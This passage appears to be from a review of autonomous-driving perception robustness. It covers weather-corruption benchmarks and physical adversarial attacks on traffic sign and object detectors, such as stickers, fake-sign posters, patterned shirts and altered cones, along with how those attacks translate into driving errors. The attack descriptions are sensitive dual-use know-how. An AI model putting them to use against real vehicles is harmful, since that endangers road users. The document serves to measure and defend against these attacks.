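Both results depend partly on how the benchmark defines severity. The narrowed lidar keeps between 210 and 90 degrees of the full circle, or 42 per cent on average. CenterPoint keeps 35 per cent of its score, so most of the loss comes from the missing view. In the motion test, the software adds errors of 0.02 to 0.10 to the matrix that describes the car's rotation. An error of 0.10 moves a point 50 metres away by 5 metres, and the mildest error, 0.02, moves it by 1 metre. The benchmark includes no estimate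 of how often a real car misjudges its own motion that badly.

Results also depend on the dataset. On KITTI-C, simulated snow cut the average precision of Focals Conv, another detector that combines both sensors, from 85.88 to 34.77, and misaligned sensors cut it to 43.01. On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion lost under 6 points in snow and almost nothing to misalignment. Dong and colleagues suggest that nuScenes detectors cope better with weather because their training recordings include conditions such as rain. The two datasets also score boxes differently. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes uses only the distance on the ground between the centres of the predicted and real boxes, which is more forgiving of a slightly misplaced box.

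The main KITTI-C results also cover only cars, so they don't show how differently the same conditions can affect the detection of pedestrians. Fog reduced the average precision of PV-RCNN, a lidar detector, from 84.39 to 79.47 on cars but from 54.49 to 0.67 on pedestrians. All four lidar detectors tested on pedestrians scored below 4 in fog. Simulated snow had the opposite effect, lowering PV-RCNN's score by 32 points on cars and by less than 2 on pedestrians. Real snow seems unlikely to hide cars but not people, so part of this pattern may come from the simulation or from the looser IoU requirement for pedestrians (0.5).

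### Whether a second sensor helps

Combining lidar with cameras usually helps when only the camera images are degraded. BEVFusion lost about 4 points of mAP to motion blur or to noise in the camera images, whereas the camera-only BEVFormer lost half its score or more. But in Xie and colleagues' tests, simulated darkness in the images lowered BEVFusion's NDS from 0.714 to 0.679, slightly below the 0.693 it scored with lidar alone.

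When a disturbance affects both camera and lidar, some detectors that combine the two do worse than lidar-only detectors, and others do better. On KITTI-C, the combined detector Focals Conv scored 44.55 in fog, compared with 79.47 for the lidar-only PV-RCNN, although Focals Conv had been slightly ahead in clear conditions. On nuScenes-C, the combined detector BEVFusion stayed 10 points ahead of the lidar-only CenterPoint in fog. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that, for all the combined systems it compared, damaged lidar data reduced accuracy more than damaged images did, and damage to both at once reduced it the most.

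Lidar failure is the most worrying case. When Xie and colleagues blanked out every camera image, the mAP of BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, fell only from 0.685 to 0.625. With the images restored and the lidar limited to the 90 degrees in front of the car, mAP fell to 0.079, yet a version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone reached 0.356. The combined system could hardly use its six working cameras because it had learned to depend on the lidar. Every combined system they tried scored zero with no lidar data at all.

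RoboDistill does much better in this respect but has the same weakness. With part of the lidar's view missing, it scored 47.34, almost the same as its lidar-only version (47.33). Its camera-only version, which this fault doesn't affect, scored 53.27. A car might therefore benefit from keeping a camera-only detector in reserve, provided it can tell that the lidar has failed. A combined system also needs a separate test for the loss of each sensor, because this fault barely changes an average over 27 disturbances.

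Earlier frames can also make up for missing data. When cameras dropped out, SOLOFusion, a camera system, kept 71 per cent of its score if it used both recent and older frames, compared with 65 per cent if it used only recent or only older ones.

### Training on the test's own weather

Scores on nuScenes-C have risen since 2023. The light version of the system in *DepthFusion* (2025) averages 63.07 mAP over the disturbances, 6.68 points below its clean score. RoboDistill averages 65.5 over its 27 results, about 5 points below its clean score and 4.5 above BEVFusion's average. It loses at most 2.5 points in simulated weather.

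But before training RoboDistill's detector, Song and colleagues trained its image network to restore driving images that they had damaged with the benchmark's own types of disturbance. They nevertheless call these disturbances "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in the training data. On KITTI-C, the system scored 56.76 in rain with an ordinary version of the network and 86.81 with the specially trained one. On nuScenes-C, the special training raised the score by only 2.6 points in rain, but by 10.7 in sunlight. This training also used many driving scenes, so the comparisons can't separate the benefit of seeing more roads from the benefit of seeing the test's types of disturbance in advance.

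Xie and colleagues advise against evaluating a model on RoboBEV after training it on RoboBEV's disturbances, because this defeats the purpose of the benchmark. In their results, such training raised BEVFormer's NDS in simulated snow from 0.186 to 0.381, while its clean score hardly changed. Its NDS with cameras missing rose only from 0.315 to 0.327. A company that wants its cars to cope with snow should consider training on simulated snow, but it then needs a different test to find out how the cars cope with something its engineers did not think of.

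More general training may help with failed cameras. Hiding parts of the camera input during an early stage of training raised the NDS of another detector, PETR, from 0.235 to 0.276 when cameras dropped out.

### Simulated and recorded weather

The obvious objection to all these numbers is that simulated fog differs from real fog. Dong and colleagues accept that there is a gap but maintain that detectors perform consistently in simulated and real bad weather. Their evidence comes from the nuScenes recordings marked as made in rain or at night. The table shows mAP for six of the ten detectors they compared.

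| Detector | Sensors | All recordings | Simulated rain | Real rain | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.45 | 66.13 | 68.71 | 67.50 | 39.47 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.38 | 65.35 | 66.62 | 66.37 | 41.56 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.28 | 56.08 | 54.20 | 56.69 | 30.98 |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.65 | 24.97 | 43.95 | 41.88 | 21.21 |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.71 | 20.39 | 36.25 | 34.99 | 16.04 |
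| PointPillars | Lidar | 27.69 | 27.71 | 27.12 | 27.41 | 18.74 |

Simulated and real rain give results within 3 points of each other for the detectors with lidar in this table, but not for the camera systems. Simulated rain lowered BEVFormer's score by 40 per cent, yet BEVFormer scored slightly higher in real rain than on the recordings as a whole. Dong and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the difficulty of producing realistic images, and argue that the relative performance of the models is still consistent.

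That is mostly true among detectors with the same sensors, but not between detectors with different sensors. The lidar-based PointPillars beats the camera-based BEVFormer by almost 3 points in simulated rain but trails it by 17 in real rain, so the simulated test would have misled someone choosing between cameras and lidar for a rainy city. All ten detectors rank in the same order in real rain as on the undamaged recordings, whereas simulated rain changes the order. The ordinary accuracy test therefore predicted the ranking in this rain better than the simulation did, though that may not hold for heavier rain or for detectors that were never trained on rain.

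Recordings made in different conditions can differ in more than the weather or light. In the night column, CenterPoint lost 45 per cent of its score, even though it uses no camera and a lidar provides its own light. The night recordings must differ from the day ones in something besides darkness, perhaps the places or the mix of traffic. Using separate bad-weather collections makes this worse, because different cars with different sensors recorded them in different cities. *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (2024) rejects them as benchmarks and uses simulation instead. This is a reasonable way to test how fog affects a detector, but it leaves open whether the simulated fog is realistic.

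Xie and colleagues checked their simulations in two ways. First, they compared the brightness of pixels in simulated and real bad weather and found similar distributions. This is weak support, because in their own results motion blur hardly changed the distribution but badly harmed detectors, while fog changed it far more and did little harm. The second check was more informative. They trained FCOS3D on daytime recordings and tested it on real night ones, where its NDS fell from 0.387 to 0.085. Adding simulated disturbances to the training images raised the night score to 0.125. For a detector trained in dry weather and tested in real rain, the same method raised the score from 0.320 to 0.330. The simulations therefore have something in common with real darkness and rain, but a detector trained on them still loses about two-thirds of its daytime score at night.

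A fog chamber avoids some of the problems with both methods, because the fog is real and the experimenter controls it. The DENSE dataset includes about 1,500 samples from a fog chamber and about 12,000 from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), which uses DENSE alongside KITTI-C, gives the visibility in DENSE's real fog as 20 to 100 metres. Visibility is usually taken as about $3/\alpha$, so the five levels of lidar fog in KITTI-C range from 600 metres down to 50. Only the two most severe levels are at least as thick as the thinnest fog in DENSE, and neither is as thick as the thickest. A detector's average over the five levels therefore mostly reflects its performance in fog where a driver can still see well over 100 metres.

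## Attacks on traffic sign recognition

Unlike fog, which degrades every sign along a road, a sticker affects only the sign it is on. A car's camera may record that sign in a hundred frames as the car approaches. Most studies have reported a frame-level result, the share of these frames in which the attack worked. A road authority would be more interested in a system-level result, the share of approaches in which the car misses the sign altogether. The two results can differ greatly.

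### Counting frames

One of the best-known early attacks put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a neural network misclassify it as a specific other sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports success in 100 per cent of laboratory images and 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car.

The network was a classifier that received pictures already cropped to the sign, but a car has to find the sign first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that the altered signs did not fool two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It argued that attacking a detector is a different and probably harder problem, because the pattern has to keep working as the sign's size, the viewing angle and the position of the bounding box change.

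Attacks designed for detectors soon followed. In the indoor tests of *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), posters and stickers hid a stop sign from the detector in at least 85 per cent of frames. In an appearing attack, stickers on surfaces such as a cupboard and an office wall made the detector report stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered advertisements and logos so that a network would read them as traffic signs, and reported success rates above 95 per cent. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) covered both hiding and appearing attacks, and reported success in up to 92.4 per cent of frames at distances of 1 to 25 metres.

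If an attack hides a stop sign in 85 of 100 frames, the detector still reports the sign in the other 15. Whether the car stops depends on what its software does with those 15 reports, which the attack's success rate doesn't measure.

A few researchers tested their signs on a real car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial recognition system in real driving. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia and Lu (2022) mainly attacked a sign recogniser built on YOLO v5, but also reported success against a commercial system. Each of these road tests used a single car model, so they could not show whether the results held for other cars.

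### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues, who found that commercial cars remember signs, ran the first large comparison. They tested four models from leading brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models without saying which one they had not tested. They estimate that the tested systems made up at least a third of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the country in 2023.

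The road tests covered only hiding attacks. The team chose the three that had already worked as transfer attacks on physical signs, from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, *Seeing isn't Believing* and Jia and Lu's paper. These seemed most likely to work on a car whose software the attacker has never seen. The team computed each attack once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which served as surrogates for the unknown network in the car. This gave six patterns for each type of sign.

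The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car was tested on both signs and the other three on one each. With six patterns for each of these five pairs of car and sign, there were 30 combinations. The team ran each combination three times, outdoors on sunny afternoons. An attack failed if the car displayed the sign correctly.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded in every run of the other two, which both involved the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent.

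Part of that gap arises because the original papers counted frames, while the road tests counted whole runs. The one vulnerable car did much worse than the average. Two patterns computed without access to its software hid the sign every time, a worse result than most of the research networks had produced. Three runs are too few, however, to distinguish a rate of 100 per cent from a somewhat lower one.

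UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced that stickers "can confuse self-driving vehicles". The tests support this for one car out of four, and they measured what the car displayed, not how it drove.

### How cars remember signs

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues showed four car models a stop sign for one second and then hid it for 60 seconds. Three of the four were still displaying the sign at the end. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Once such a car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the sign no longer matters, for instance because the car has passed it.

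When a car remembers the signs it detects, attacks with the same frame-level success rate can have different system-level success rates. Suppose an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, so it succeeds in 50 per cent of frames. If it is a hiding attack, the car detects and stores the real sign before the attack starts to work, so the system-level success rate is zero. If it is an appearing attack, the car detects and stores the false sign in the near half, so the system-level success rate is 100 per cent.

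The team turned this reasoning into two formulas. They divide the last $d$ metres before the sign into $n$ equal stretches. In stretch $i$, the attack succeeds in a share $f_i$ of the frames. The car travels at $v$ metres per second and needs at least $t$ seconds to memorise a detected sign, so it covers $vt$ metres in that time. A stretch of $d/n$ metres therefore contains $d/(nvt)$ chances to memorise the sign.

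A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance in every stretch. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities:

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance, and each of those failures has a probability of $1 - f_i$. Its system-level success rate is therefore

$$\mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

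For example, suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, can read a sign from 30 metres away and needs 0.6 seconds to memorise it. The car has $30/(10 \times 0.6) = 5$ chances to memorise the sign. If both attacks have a frame-level success rate of 50 per cent throughout the approach, a hiding attack succeeds on $0.5^5$ of approaches, or 3.1 per cent, and an appearing attack on $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9 per cent.

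Speed also affects how often the attacks succeed. At 20 metres per second, the same car has only 2.5 chances, and the hiding attack's success rate rises to 17.7 per cent while the appearing attack's falls to 82.3 per cent. A slow test drive may therefore make a hiding attack look less dangerous than it would be on a faster road.

Wang and colleagues prove that a hiding attack never has a higher system-level success rate than an appearing attack with the same frame-level success rate. This is because a hiding attack must succeed at every chance, while an appearing attack has to succeed at least once.

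### Old results, recalculated

When the researchers applied the formulas to the existing attacks, a white-box success rate for hiding a sign fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent. This is close to the 5.9 per cent ($0.568^5$) expected if the system has five independent chances to detect the sign. For hiding attacks transferred from one network to another, the recalculated rate was about 13 per cent.

In some papers, the recalculation also reversed the ranking of the two attacks, so that the appearing attack became more effective than the hiding attack. Ordinary success rates can produce this reversal. With five equal chances, a hiding attack that works in 70 per cent of frames succeeds on 17 per cent of approaches, while an appearing attack that works in 40 per cent of frames succeeds on 92 per cent.

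Some improvements in attack design had almost no effect at the system level. One raised the frame-level rate by more than 20 percentage points but the system-level rate by only about one. The formula gives a similar result if an attack improves from 20 to 40 per cent of frames, because $0.4^5$ is only about 1 per cent. For the same reason, frame counts could make a defence look much better or worse than it is, so evaluators should not rely on them to compare defences against hidden signs either.

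### Whether memory explains the road tests

The recalculated transfer rate of 13 per cent is much closer than the original 51.6 per cent to the 6.67 per cent measured on the road. Memory may have protected the cars, but the closer match does not prove it.

But one of the four models had no such memory. It should have been the easiest to fool, yet it resisted all six patterns on the stop sign. The only model that the attacks fooled had the memory. One car without memory is a small sample, but memory can't explain why this car resisted.

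The scoring makes the comparison a little less clear than it looks. An attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign correctly. If a brief display was enough, each pattern had several chances to fail even on a car without memory, and this rule would have had roughly the same effect on that car's results as memory had on the others'.

The pattern of successes is harder to reconcile with the formula. If each run had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, a given combination would succeed three times out of three only about once in 450 tries, and most of the combinations that succeeded at all would do so only once. Instead, two combinations always worked and 28 never did. The outcome apparently depended on the match between a particular pattern and a particular car, not on luck during the approach.

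The most likely explanation is that most of the patterns failed to transfer. A pattern computed on YOLO v5 may have no effect on a network with a different design and different training images, in which case the car's memory of signs makes no difference. Memory would still defeat patterns that work in only some frames. Separating the two effects would require the car's frame-by-frame detections, which a manufacturer could obtain but outside researchers looking at a dashboard could not.

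### What the formulas assume

The independence assumption is as doubtful for attacks as it was for natural errors. The table shows how much it matters for an attack that works in half of all frames when the system has five chances to memorise the sign.

| Assumption | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every chance is independent | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Works in 90% of frames on half the approaches and in 10% on the others | 29.5% | 70.5% |
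| Works in every frame on half the approaches and in none on the others | 50% | 50% |
| Frames are independent, but the car must detect the sign in three frames running at one of the chances | 51.3% | 48.7% |

In the second and third rows, clustering again means more missed signs and fewer false ones. The road tests look more like the third row than the first, because their runs had either three successes or none.

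The last row concerns the formulas' use of a single frame's success rate for each chance, although the car may record several frames while memorising a sign. If the car stores a sign only after three detections in a row, a hiding attack needs to spoil just one frame in each group of three, while an appearing attack has to succeed in all three. Hiding then becomes slightly easier than appearing. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that both attacks have equal success rates at each chance, because equal rates per frame no longer guarantee equal rates per chance.

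Manufacturers seldom publish their rules for accepting a sign. An evaluator who doesn't know the rule is better off counting the outcomes of whole approaches to a sign than calculating them from frame-level results. The formulas still show that a frame-level rate alone is compatible with almost any system-level rate.

The formulas also ignore the distance at which the car detects the sign. A false stop sign that the car first detects at two metres counts as much as one it first detects at 30 metres, although only the second leaves time to react.

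### Making false signs appear

Wang told UC Irvine that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. At the time, only the memory test and the formulas supported this claim, since the road tests had covered only hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested fake signs on the road. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce posters that look like street art or logos but that a detector classifies as a particular sign.

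The frame-level test, one of three used to measure DiffSign's success, used a printed poster 60 centimetres square, filmed from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. DiffSign succeeded in 83.3 per cent of frames overall. For the false stop sign, the rate was 85.4 per cent in sunshine and 47.8 per cent at night, while the rate for the false 5 km/h speed limit stayed above 96 per cent in all three kinds of light.

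For the system-level test, the team drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. An experimenter in the back seat checked whether the false sign appeared on the car's displays. Between runs, the driver moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear so that one success would not be counted several times. The false signs, a 5 km/h limit and a warning about children crossing, appeared in 97 per cent of runs.

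The formulas predict this contrast with the 6.67 per cent for hiding attacks, but the comparison is not a controlled test of them because the attacks and the signs were different. DiffSign also transfers unusually well. In digital tests on eight detectors it averaged 82.7 per cent, while the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* scored 98.6 per cent on the network it was computed on and only 17.0 per cent on average. Much of DiffSign's success on the road may come from how well it transfers rather than from the cars' memory.

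Ma and colleagues also argue that memory would raise the weak night-time result for stop signs to a 100 per cent success rate at the system level. Five independent chances at 47.8 per cent each would give a SysAA of 96 per cent, so the claim is plausible. It is still only a calculation, because they tested the commercial cars on a sunny afternoon and with other signs.

Their last test counted how often a simulated car stopped for a false stop sign. The car stopped in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with earlier attacks, including the one from *Seeing isn't Believing*. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to range. In their outdoor recordings, a detector recognised the *Seeing isn't Believing* pattern only from about 15 metres, compared with 30 for DiffSign, and they argue that the shorter range leaves the car too little time to respond. The older attack would still get a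 high SysAA score if it worked reliably over those last 15 metres, which is a practical reason to prefer counting stops.

Other recent work is divided between the two kinds of measurement. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts patches along the edges of real signs and counts successes image by image, at different distances and angles. Its success rate is almost 80 per cent in white-box tests. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses an infrared light display to make image classifiers mislabel signs, and also counts wrong labels. Neither result can be converted into a number of missed signs without knowing how the errors are distributed as a car approaches a sign.

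*AdROD* (2026), by contrast, judges a defence against patches on stop signs by whether a simulated car stops safely, stops on or slightly beyond the line, or misses the stop. The car begins to stop after detecting the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. One version of the defence tracks a sign and treats its disappearance for several frames as a possible attack. This version works less well at high speed, partly because the camera records fewer frames of the sign, which is the effect of $v$ in the formulas.

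### A false stop sign on two shirts

A poster beside the road is in view only briefly. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put the false stop sign on pedestrians' shirts in the driving simulator CARLA. They used an image of a red camellia flower, which slightly resembles a stop sign, and added an adversarial pattern computed on YOLO v5. The simulated car used Simlingo, which interprets camera images with a language model and was the only one of the 27 driving programs they tried that stopped properly for real stop signs.

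The researchers counted a success only if the car came to a complete stop while Simlingo was reporting a stop sign. One pedestrian wearing the whole image never caused this in ten runs, standing or walking. The table shows results for two pedestrians who each wear half the image, placed so that the halves line up from the camera's position.

| Shirts | Stop-sign reports per run, standing | Full stops, standing | Stop-sign reports per run, walking | Full stops, walking |
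|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 21.8 | 0 of 10 | 13.0 | 1 of 10 |
| Plain flower | 26.3 | 0 of 10 | 23.0 | 3 of 10 |
| Flower with pattern | 25.8 | 0 of 10 | 22.3 | 5 of 10 |

The standing pairs caused more stop-sign reports than the walking pairs but never stopped the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that pedestrians who kept pace with the car stayed in view for longer and slowed it down before it reached the junction, making a full stop more likely. Counting reports alone would have made the standing pairs seem more dangerous.

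The plain flower acts as a control patch. On YOLO v5, the computed pattern was essential, with a success rate of 32.57 per cent compared with 0.66 per cent for the plain flower. But Simlingo reported stop signs slightly more often for the plain flower than for the patterned one, and the difference between three stops and five in ten runs could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that the flower worked by itself. For Simlingo, then, there is some evidence that red flowers moving alongside the car can make it stop, but very little that the attacker needs to compute a pattern.

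## From a perception error to a driving error

In the shirt experiment, the simulated car could detect a false stop sign many times without stopping. In a conventional self-driving system, a detection passes through several programs before it can trigger the brakes. A tracker links detections from frame to frame, sensor fusion combines cameras with lidar or radar, prediction software estimates where other road users will go, and a planner chooses a path and a speed. Any of these can correct a perception error, pass it on or make it worse.

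### How late a detection can come

A car that has to stop at a line must confirm the sign, react and brake before it gets there. If it travels at $v$ metres per second, needs $t_c$ seconds to confirm the sign and $t_r$ to react, and slows down at $a$ metres per second squared, it must first detect the sign from a distance of at least

$$d = v(t_c + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the camera records 20 frames per second, the tracker needs four detections in a row (about 0.2 seconds) and the reaction takes one second.

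| Speed | Hard braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) | Wet road (2.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 24 m | 32 m | 39 m |
| 30 mph | 31 m | 43 m | 54 m |
| 35 mph | 39 m | 55 m | 70 m |

At 30 mph, even with hard braking, the car must detect the sign at least 31 metres (2.3 seconds) before the line to stop there. If it first detects the sign at 25 metres, it crosses the line at 19 mph. If it first detects the sign within the last 16 metres, it doesn't slow down before the line, because it covers that distance before it starts to brake. Perfect detection over those 16 metres would still improve a frame-level score.

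### What a tracker does with missed signs

Trackers usually have one rule for starting to follow an object and another for dropping it. Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, is set to start following an object after four detections in a row and drop it after six misses in a row (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*).

Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames. If the tracker is already following the sign, it has a 71 per cent chance of still following it a second later. If it hasn't started, it has only a 25 per cent chance of starting within that second. The tracker therefore reduces the effect of missed detections once it has confirmed the sign, but increases their effect before then.

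Wang and colleagues tested whether hiding attacks make a car run a stop sign. They printed signs with five existing attacks, filmed them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them in each distance range. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. A tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controls used the remaining detections to drive the car.

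The attacks had hidden the sign in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, but none made the car run a stop sign that it would otherwise have obeyed. They worked mostly at long range, where the car didn't yet need to detect the sign. Under one attack, for example, the detector YOLO v3 still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, so the tracker registered the sign early enough for the car to stop.

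This result depends on the settings. At 35 mph with gentle braking, one of the attacks caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of another system, Autoware. With hard braking, it caused none. When the researchers redesigned this attack for the distances that matter to the car, it succeeded in 62.3 per cent of frames, up from 41.0 per cent, and violations at 35 mph went from none of the runs to all of them. Without any redesign, an existing attack that hides pedestrians with a printed shirt led to collisions in about 47 per cent of runs on average. With YOLO v3, its collision rate rose from zero at 25 mph to 80 per cent at 35 mph.

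The zero for stop signs may also understate the risk because the simulator deleted each detection independently. Real misses cluster, and a cluster of six is enough to make the tracker drop the sign. In the road tests of commercial cars, one car missed the sign in every run with two of the patterns.

### Errors in position and motion

A misplaced bounding box can do more damage than a missing one because the tracker calculates speed from changes in position. Suppose three consecutive frames each place a stopped car 10 centimetres further to the side. At 20 frames per second, the tracker would calculate a sideways speed of 2 metres per second, and the prediction software may predict that the lane will soon be clear. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes an attack that shifts boxes in only a few frames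 but causes a tracking error that persists after the detector has recovered.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examined position errors in cars that share sensor data. In a simulator, false data about a vehicle's position made the receiving car brake needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads, cutting its speed by 52 per cent within a second. When the data wrongly showed a stopped vehicle as outside the lane, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

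### Attacks on camera and lidar together

Sensor fusion should compensate for errors that affect only one sensor. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) distinguish early fusion, which combines the sensors' data before looking for objects, from late fusion, which compares finished detections. A sticker on a vehicle changes its colours but hardly its shape, so the lidar should still detect the vehicle. This reasoning holds only if an attacker can't fool the camera and the lidar at once.

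*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged that assumption with objects whose altered shape affects both sensors. The researchers inserted three such objects, including a slightly battered-looking traffic cone, into 100 recorded driving scenes, where the attack succeeded more than 91 per cent of the time. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none, so the altered shape caused the collisions.

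The attack was white-box, and the evidence from physical tests is weaker than the evidence from simulation. A real lidar failed to detect a full-sized object in 107 of 108 frames, but the team tested the camera and lidar together only on a miniature road, where the attack succeeded 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Few others have followed this up. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception and found that most target a single sensor. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, warn that fusion can amplify errors as well as correct them. This fits the earlier finding that some combined detectors do worse than a single sensor when the lidar fails.

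### Scoring a whole drive

In a closed-loop driving test, the simulator renders what the sensors would record, the driving software responds, and the simulator moves the car before rendering the next frame. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses this kind of test to study sensor faults, running each route with a degraded camera, a degraded lidar or both.

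Most such tests use CARLA and its driving score:

$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j$$

$R$ is the percentage of the route the car completes, and each infraction $j$ multiplies the score by a penalty $p_j$. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists penalties of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

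Sahu and colleagues attacked the cameras of two end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data into driving commands or a path without separate programs for each step. One attack imitates the blur that loud sound can cause in a stabilised camera, and another imitates electromagnetic interference.

| Model and condition | Route completed | Combined penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, no attack | 100% | 1.00 | 100 |
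| Transfuser, blur in every frame | 64.8% | 0.0019 | 0.13 |
| Transfuser, strong interference in every frame | 0.26% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Interfuser, no attack | 74.2% | 1.00 | 74.2 |
| Interfuser, strong interference in every 11th frame | 100% | 1.00 | 100 |

The main result is that Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13. The blurred car and the car with interference scored almost the same, but their driving was not equally dangerous. The blurred car kept going and committed a long series of infractions that would have endangered many people, while the car with interference got stuck after about 3 metres without committing any. Interfuser's higher score under attack is probably due to chance, because all the tests used a single route of 1,130 metres and Interfuser had driven so cautiously in the clean run that it ran out of time.

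Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found that the driving score can reward a collision. They parked two cars on either side of a road and moved them closer together until no car could pass safely. The table covers three runs at each of the four widths they classed as blocked.

| Driving model | Stopped | Made contact | Mean driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 52.2 |
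| TF++ | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 40.6 |
| TFv6 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 39.1 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 36.1 |

SimLingo won by scraping past the parked cars and completing more of the route. Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy:

$$DA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Pr(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + \Pr(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\right]$$

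A car that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always drives on scores at most 0.5. The expert scored 0.74 over several kinds of scene, and TFv6, the best learned model, scored 0.60. Repeated runs are necessary because the simulator can give different results from the same starting settings.

Scoring rules add further uncertainty. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that one model scored 65.89 or 73.86 on the popular Bench2Drive benchmark, depending on how the rules treat slow driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that the benchmark's comfort measure mostly reflects how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two. A robustness study should therefore report collisions, each kind of violation and route completion separately.

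Tests without a closed loop can also mislead, because their measures can disagree. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), two driving models stayed close to the expected path when their sensors degraded, but their collision measure rose to 907.69 per cent in extreme weather. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches on recorded drives and found that the share of unsafe times to collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent for one planner. On one drive, however, a random control patch had an attack success rate of 100 per cent against another planner without changing its collision rate.

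### When perception is right and the driving is wrong

Bench2Drive also has a weakness as a test of robustness. Its routes are about 150 metres long, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that models have already seen the test environments in training. To address this, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of CARLA routes for *Fail2Drive*. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the unfamiliar routes.

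Much of this had little to do with perception. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, yet its success rate fell from 85 to 58 per cent, the largest relative drop. On a completely blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed. Perception errors were sometimes harmless. TransFuser++ misjudged which way badly parked cars were facing but still steered round them.

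Stickers, snow and other alterations to stop signs had no effect on three of the four best models. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign infractions in 33 per cent of scenes, up from 6 per cent. It generally recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, a failure that a frame-level test would have missed. All four models failed when a wall, usually with a picture of a road on it, stood across the road, even TransFuser++, which uses lidar.

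### Disagreement as a warning sign

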